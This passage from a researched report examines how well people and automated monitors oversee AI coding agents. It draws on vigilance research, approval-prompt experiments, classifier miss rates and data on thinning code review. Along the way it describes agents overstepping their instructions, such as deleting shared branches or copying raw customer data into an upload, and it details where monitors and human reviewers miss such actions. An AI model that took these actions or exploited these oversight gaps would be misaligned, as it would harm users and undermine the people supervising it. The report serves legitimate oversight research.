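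The number of interventions also depends on how much goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users may have had less to correct. The study did not count the harmful actions and faulty results that experienced users missed, so it does not show whether they supervise better.

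The evidence therefore suggests that experienced users have replaced some checks before an action with corrections during the work. This is probably sensible for most coding, because people can test code and undo changes, but it is a bad approach for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that such actions make up only 0.8% of the tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. At that rate, the programmer's ten agents would still take about 19 irreversible actions among their 2,400 calls in an afternoon, and with automatic approval she would get no prompt before any of them.

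When Anthropic did the study, users of Claude Code had to turn on automatic approval themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a form of automated approval is now the default on several plans. A high rate of automatic approval will therefore no longer show that users have come to trust the agent, since many may never have changed the setting.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

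In September 2026, Anthropic described supervision on a much larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from that month. If each decision took a person one minute to check, checking them all would take more than 22,000 people working day and night for the whole month.

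Software therefore does nearly all of this checking. An automated monitor examines every action before it runs. It blocked at least 21,000 decisions over the month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system analyses the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. The low blocking rate doesn't prove that the agents rarely do harm, because a monitor that missed most harmful actions would also block very few.

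Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This claim uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic places more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured at AL5.

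Supervision at AL4 can therefore be quite light. A person must oversee the task, but doesn't have to approve each step or read the agent's records. The 26% is also a share of the company's work, so it doesn't show how many of the 30,000 agents have somebody watching them.

Human supervision at the company goes beyond the 50 weekly cases. Employees presumably look at what their own agents produce, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there. The central monitoring is meant partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which an employee who sees only her own agents could easily miss.

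All of these figures come from Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could then check how much supervision the agents actually receive.

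## Why does attention fade when most of what is checked is fine?

Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. A person who checked one decision a minute for eight hours a day would see such a case about once every 98 working days, and would have to stay equally careful throughout. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War and have found several reasons why people miss things. These reasons need different remedies, since a break may help someone who is tired but not someone who has forgotten how to do the work.

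### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the watcher had to report its occasional double steps. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people made mistakes.

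*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since Mackworth's first publication in 1948. In Mackworth's experiments, people watching a pointer detected fewer of its double steps as time went on, and the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of people's reactions. The evidence for breaks is therefore fairly good, at least for this kind of task.

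The clock test is a better guide to watching agents on the loop than to approving their actions one by one. The double step is over in a moment, and a line in a live log scrolls away, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view.

In signal detection theory, a watcher's detection rate can fall for two reasons. She may have lost sensitivity, so that she is worse at telling a double step from a single one, or she may have adopted a stricter criterion, so that she needs stronger evidence before she reports anything. The first two experimental papers to apply the theory to long watches, both from 1963, reached different conclusions about which happens.

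Researchers have disagreed since then. John Swets, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the evidence in the 1970s and found that a stricter criterion almost always accounted for at least part of the decline. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% when it did. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

Thomson and colleagues then objected that many of these losses could be an artefact. People raise almost no false alarms in an easy task, so if their criterion becomes stricter, only the number of detections drops, and the usual formula gives a lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals, and gave one group some words for other animals as well, to produce more false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to the two kinds of animal word,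 the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

A watcher may also stop paying attention for a while and miss everything, however obvious. When researchers reanalysed a large set of results with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses where an earlier analysis had found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may decline in some situations, and they doubt that a single explanation will cover every situation.

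### Rare targets

An airport screener can look at an X-ray image for as long as she likes, within reason, so her task is more like answering approval prompts than like the clock test. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this kind of task by having people search cluttered images of overlapping objects for a target such as a tool. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

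The rarest items are the hardest to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overall rate of harmful actions can therefore be misleading, because each kind of harm may be much rarer. If one agent action in 200 is harmful but there are 50 kinds of harm, each kind occurs on average once in 10,000 actions.

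Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned the job. In *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, breast cancer specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The two settings may also have differed in other ways.

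Signal detection theory can show what changes when targets become rare. The theory treats each image as providing some amount of evidence that a target is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from images with a target and from images without one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far above the midpoint between those averages the evidence must be before the person says that she sees a target. Both come from the rates of detections (H) and false alarms (F):

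d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes about −2.05. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports the rates for the same people at two levels of rarity, and these give approximate values of d′ and c.

| Searches with a target | Targets found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
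|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

People could tell the two kinds of image apart about equally well in both conditions, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The false alarms show this even without the formula, because people would not have raised 80% fewer of them if they had merely seen less well.

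A stricter criterion can be sensible. Suppose our programmer checks all 2,400 of her agents' tool calls, 12 of them harmful. If she performs as people did in the first row of the table, she stops seven harmful calls and 48 harmless ones. If she performs as in the second row, she stops five harmful calls and ten harmless ones. With the stricter criterion, she has 38 fewer needless interruptions but misses two more harmful calls. That is reasonable if the harm is a misspelt button, but terrible if it is the loss of 4,000 customer accounts.

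*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than the paper's average, because effects were larger in small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

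The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets a weak form of the same feedback whenever she approves an action and nothing breaks. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way, counting milder cases as targets once clear ones become rare. An overseer could also become stricter during a month with few problems, although Caruso and colleagues note that searches without feedback have not reliably produced this effect.

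More recent work suggests that mind wandering, as well as a shift in criterion, makes people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. The researchers relied on self-reports and could not assign mind wandering at random, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses. If the finding holds up, telling reviewers to be more suspicious will achieve little, because people whose minds are wandering aren't applying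 any criterion.

### Planted errors and alarms

If people miss things because those things are rare, one remedy is to make them more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, gave 102 people 250 letter searches, 25 of which contained a target. They added 50 searches that gave feedback. In one version, these were scattered among the others and all contained a planted target. In the other, they were grouped in a block and half contained a target. People found more of the real targets in both versions, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

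The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter helped them find that letter, but Becker and colleagues saw little benefit for a letter they never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked more often at shapes that shared features with the planted letter. A programmer whose employer plants dangerous delete commands may therefore get better at noticing delete commands but not at noticing an upload of customer data.

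Airports already use planted errors in the form of software that adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and immediately tells the screener if she has spotted a fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the United States classifies performance data from the system, so it is hard to know how well it works. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

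At the rate used in the experiment, one planted item for every five real ones, the method would also add 480 tool calls to the programmer's afternoon, or eight hours of checking at a minute each. A smaller number could still help measure how well she checks, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, with a missed error leading to a break, a change of task or retraining. However, if she caught eight of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. An employer would need weeks of results before drawing conclusions about one person.

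Another approach is to sound an alarm when something looks wrong. Hospital monitors do this when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a set limit, but a loose sensor can also set them off. Staff who hear mostly false alarms may respond more slowly or turn the alarms down, which is called alarm fatigue.

The problem can arise even with a very good detector. Suppose software flags all 12 of the harmful tool calls and only 5% of the harmless ones. The programmer gets 131 alarms in four hours, about one every two minutes, and 119 of them are false. The software still helps her a great deal, because she now has time to check every flagged call, and 9% of the calls she checks are harmful instead of 0.5%. But people in the letter search missed six in ten targets at a similar rate, 10%, so she could still approve some of the harmful calls the software flagged.

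### Trust in the machine

People may also relax when checking a machine's work because the machine is usually right. They may stop checking closely, which psychologists call complacency, or accept what the machine proposes despite evidence to the contrary, which is called automation bias. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey links both to how people direct their attention.

This differs from the rare-target effect because the agent supplies an opinion as well as something to check. Suppose the agent explains, before showing its delete command, that it is removing inactive accounts to speed up searches. The programmer reads a sensible reason before she has thought about what else the accounts are for. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

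People's past experience with a system also affects how well they catch its errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) summarises Spatola's own experiments on different kinds of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers, instead of supporting people's own deliberation, led to greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

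The proposed remedy is for people to record their own view before they see the machine's. Our programmer could write down which tables she expects an agent to change, then open its plan and compare. She could do this for ten plans, though not for 2,400 tool calls. It would reduce anchoring and leave a record that somebody could audit later. The supporting research concerns people who receive a recommendation from an AI system, which is simpler than supervising ten agents. She might also dislike the extra step, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

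### Skill and awareness

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and know about what is going on, yet they are expected to take over when something unusual happens. This was an argument about how automation changes a job, not the result of a single experiment.

Mica Endsley has studied situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening in a system. People lose it when they only receive information about the work instead of taking an active part in it, and they then struggle to step in when the automation fails.

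A person who delegates work can lose awareness of its details in an afternoon and the skill to do it over months or years. If the programmer had worked on the database herself, she would probably have learned which reports use the old accounts. Because she delegated the job, she may not know this at five o'clock, even if her skill hasn't changed since that morning. After a year of delegating such jobs, she may also have forgotten how to restore a deleted table. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners who delegate from the start may never acquire the skill.

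Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI assistance, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. This should help maintain their skills, but it won't help the programmer know what her agents did today. To stay aware of a particular job, she would have to do part of it herself or follow it closely. The recommendation is plausible, but it is based on evidence that unused skills decline, not on a trial showing that unaided practice makes people better at catching agents' errors.

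### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi bring these mechanisms together in their position paper of August 2026, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can follow, so she relies on quick judgements, such as whether an explanation is fluent. Each time, she gets less practice at the careful thinking that oversight requires, which leaves her less prepared for the next decision. Her hasty approvals may also become training data for later agents.

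The slogan combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people check poorly after long or monotonous oversight. Research on sustained watching and rare targets supports this well, though mostly with people looking at clocks, letters and X-rays. The second is that using AI systems makes people lastingly worse at judging the systems' work. For this, Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of skill loss and overreliance, most of them about automation or generative AI more broadly. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a programmer will overlook a dangerous command.

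Their evidence about people who oversee agents consists mainly of interviews with developers and published self-reports. These show that people take shortcuts, lose touch with the code and find the work mind-numbing, but they can't show that a person catches fewer errors after six months of overseeing agents than at the start. A 2026 experiment with 1,053 testers is more direct evidence of how often people stop a dangerous action, but showing a long-term decline would require a study that follows overseers over time.

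The trials of breaks and planted errors described above also did not involve people overseeing agents, nor did the research behind recording one's own view first. Breaks take so little time that an employer could reasonably introduce them anyway. Planted errors take far more time, so it would make sense to test them on a small group of overseers first.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions while they keep track of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, but this reply is weaker because better agents might also make fewer mistakes. The research on rare targets provides a stronger answer, because radiologists and airport screeners have had every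 reason to adapt and still show the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted.

Better tools are only part of the solution, although others argue that poor tools are the real problem and that clearer explanations and fuller records would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools, such as grouping related changes so that a person can review them together. But an explanation can be wrong, and it is useful only if the person thinks about it. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, particularly when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to look closely. A better display also won't relieve a reviewer's tiredness or remove a target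 that rewards quick approval.

Some tools could monitor the overseer instead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether she spends less time on each review or disagrees with the agent less often. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to evaluate staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. A reviewer who refuses fewer actions may also have a better agent rather than have grown careless. If she still catches planted errors as often as before, the agent has probably improved.

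## How often do people stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment designed to compare people answering approval prompts in Claude Code with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action can go ahead. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

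Of the same set of commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). With so many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that it allowed, so both stopped 137.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
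|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also checked the commands that the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

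Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on fading attention. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. People who approve everything at a glance may also reach 50 prompts sooner than people who read each one, so part of the drop could reflect who was still answering prompts rather than fatigue.

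### How far the result can be trusted

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A programmer might approve a deletion in a test environment that she would refuse on her firm's customer database, which would make 13.6% too low. But developers also report light checking in their ordinary work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully read most or all of their agents' code. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports from volunteers don't measure how often developers catch dangerous actions, but they give little reason to think that high stakes are enough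 to make people careful.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual and inflated the figure. It could also have made them less careful, and the figure too low, if they assumed the researchers would not let anything bad happen.

The planted commands may have been easier to spot than real ones, because they replaced what the agent had proposed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A reviewer who has just asked for a clean-up expects a delete command and could easily approve this one.

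The experiment planted only one command per tester, so it can't show whether a few careful people stop nearly every dangerous command or everyone stops about one in seven. An employer could solve the problem by choosing reviewers well in the first case, but not in the second. The experiment also can't show whether the testers who didn't stop the command misjudged it or never read it. If people stop nine in ten of the dangerous commands they read and none of those they don't read, a rate of 13.6% would mean that about 15% of testers had read the command.

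Anthropic sells the classifier, which did better than the testers, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't check whether they favored the classifier. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions, compared with 11% of the planted commands in this test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous cases, found an even higher miss rate. These results give more reason to doubt the classifier's 89% than the testers' 13.6%.

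Such cases are hard to score because people often disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky and reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using clearly dangerous commands avoids most of this problem, but it means the 13.6% figure applies only to blatant cases.

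Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, and people working on live systems, where mistakes do the most damage, may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

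These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but manual approval as people ordinarily practise it is probably still unreliable. Even if people's detection rate tripled when they worked on their own projects, they would still approve about six in ten dangerous commands. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible only if they check much more carefully than the testers did.

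### What the prompt shows

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each received 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file into which it has copied raw invoice rows. The request looks harmless on its own, like the upload of the exported customer table described earlier.

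Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
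| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Even with the shortest prompt, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to expect trouble. They also made only 12 decisions and had no coding to do in between. The two studies used different people and different dangers, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

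Most of the improvement across the four designs came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last design over the log is uncertain, because the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Still, the results suggest that the 13.6% figure depends on the prompts as well as the people reading them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line.

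Better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, the programmer would need about 11 hours to answer 2,400 prompts with the shortest design and 22 hours with the last one. She has four hours, so a fuller prompt would help her only if something else first reduced the number of prompts.

Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, accepted that people stop paying attention to prompts, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode withstands malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

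### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. In an earlier report, the company put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every action if nearly all of them were harmless.

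Suppose an agent's users answer 10,000 approval prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and approve 97%. The 300 actions they refuse could include all 10 dangerous ones or none, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone how carefully they checked.

| How people respond | Prompts refused | Dangerous actions stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They refuse only dangerous actions | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
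| They refuse every dangerous action and 290 harmless ones | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| They stop dangerous actions as often as the testers did | 300 | about 1 | 97% |
| They refuse 3% of prompts at random | 300 | 0.3 on average | 97% |
| They approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, people would stop one or two of the 10 dangerous actions, and almost all of their 300 refusals would block harmless ones. A manager who saw 300 refusals in the records might think the reviewers were doing their job. To check whether they were, she would need to know which actions were dangerous, which is why Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous actions.

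Refusing a harmless action can be the right decision. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many refusals therefore probably keep the agent on task, and a user can be good at this while missing the rare command that would do serious damage.

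Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they clearly don't accept them all by reflex. But a plan is often a draft, and users may reject it simply to ask for changes. The higher rejection rate for plans than for commands therefore doesn't prove that people are better at noticing danger in plans.

Approval rates also leave out actions that never triggered a prompt. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. If a quarter of dangerous actions happened in sessions without prompts, and people stopped 13.6% of the rest, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous actions.

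*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but the script can contain any instructions. The reports can't show how often either situation leads to harm, since people who had no trouble had nothing to report.

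Fewer people now face approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default by 12 November 2026.

### Confidence and silent defects

Reviewing finished work gives people more time than an approval prompt does, but they can still miss faults without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks provided, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

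Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, but their confidence remained a poor guide to whether a solution was good. Managers will therefore learn little about the quality of the work by asking reviewers how confident they are.

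Most of the people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases:

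- In six cases, they relied on the required check alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 35, they produced evidence of the defect. They failed to recognise it in five of these cases and failed to fix it in four more.
- In the remaining two, they fixed the defect after inspecting and editing the code by hand.

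Many of these people were paying attention but didn't know what to test. Skill seems to have helped. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a programmer may use agents every day without getting better at finding the agents' mistakes.

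People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also went longer without typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured a reviewer's care by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate her best work poorly. Reviewers' own ratings of their thoroughness were somewhat more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

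A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The detection rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were short exercises with planted faults, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth the effort of checking closely. People might do better on code they have to maintain, but that code would also be longer, and nobody would have told them that the checks were incomplete.

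## What happens when agents do more than people can review?

The reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* opened the code but missed most of the silent defects. When agents produce more than people can read, nobody looks at some of the work at all. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. In the queue calculated earlier, requests piled up without limit once they arrived faster than one person could settle them. Few companies would let software changes pile up like that, and one company's records show what happened instead.

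### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the results in the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company was already keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so its gain in output is probably larger than most companies could expect.

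By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase. Comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if the new target led everyone to open 10% more pull requests in a given month, only an increase beyond 10% counted towards the effect of AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" means that people start at different times.

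The main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as someone started, and the rest built up with use. This assumes that the output of developers who took up AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Their output was flat before they started, which supports the assumption, but some may have changed other working habits in the same month. Some other methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

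The review figures have no such comparison. They are company-wide trends, so they show what changed as AI use spread, but not how much of the change AI caused.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, partly because more people were writing code. About 90% of them were labelled as written by AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The load in lines of code probably grew even more, because the median pull request went from 35 lines to 61.

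The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an automated reviewer reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, at least half of all pull requests therefore had both kinds of review, and at most 16% had neither.

The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

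People did more reviewing, though these percentages can make it look as if they did less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same two periods, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
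| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. He and colleagues found the same limit among individual reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

As with approval prompts, the record of an approval doesn't show how closely anyone looked. People may have reached the limit of what they could review and approved the rest without careful review, or they may have read the changes carefully, found nothing wrong and approved them without comment.

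The company's overall merge times hid the delays for pull requests that people commented on. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaked at about 66 hours, and then fell because more pull requests were merged without a human comment. For those that did receive one, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

### What the flat revert rate shows

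As review thinned, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Their share should have risen if human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults. Among developers using AI, reverts grew 1.4 times while total output grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues also checked whether the author of an AI-written change soon had to repair something. They found that authors were generally more active in the same part of the company's code after such a change. Within a week, they were more likely to open a bug fix there, and more likely by almost the same amount to open a new feature.

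This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It may also mean that much of the lost review had been catching very little.

However, a small loss would be hard to see in these figures. Before the target, roughly 3% of pull requests were reverts, judging by the counts of the other types. The share of pull requests that received a review with comments fell by 18 percentage points. If one in 100 of those reviews had prevented a revert, losing them would have raised the revert rate from 3% to about 3.2%. With an average of about 7,000 pull requests a month, the monthly rate would often change by that much by chance. If one in ten had prevented a revert, the rate would have risen to nearly 5%, which would have been noticeable. The flat rate therefore makes a large benefit from these reviews unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

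Counting reverts also misses faults that come to light slowly. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. After a few months, other code may depend on the change, and the team will probably write a repair instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than output as a whole. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI tools also title changes more consistently, which may have made fixes easier to count.

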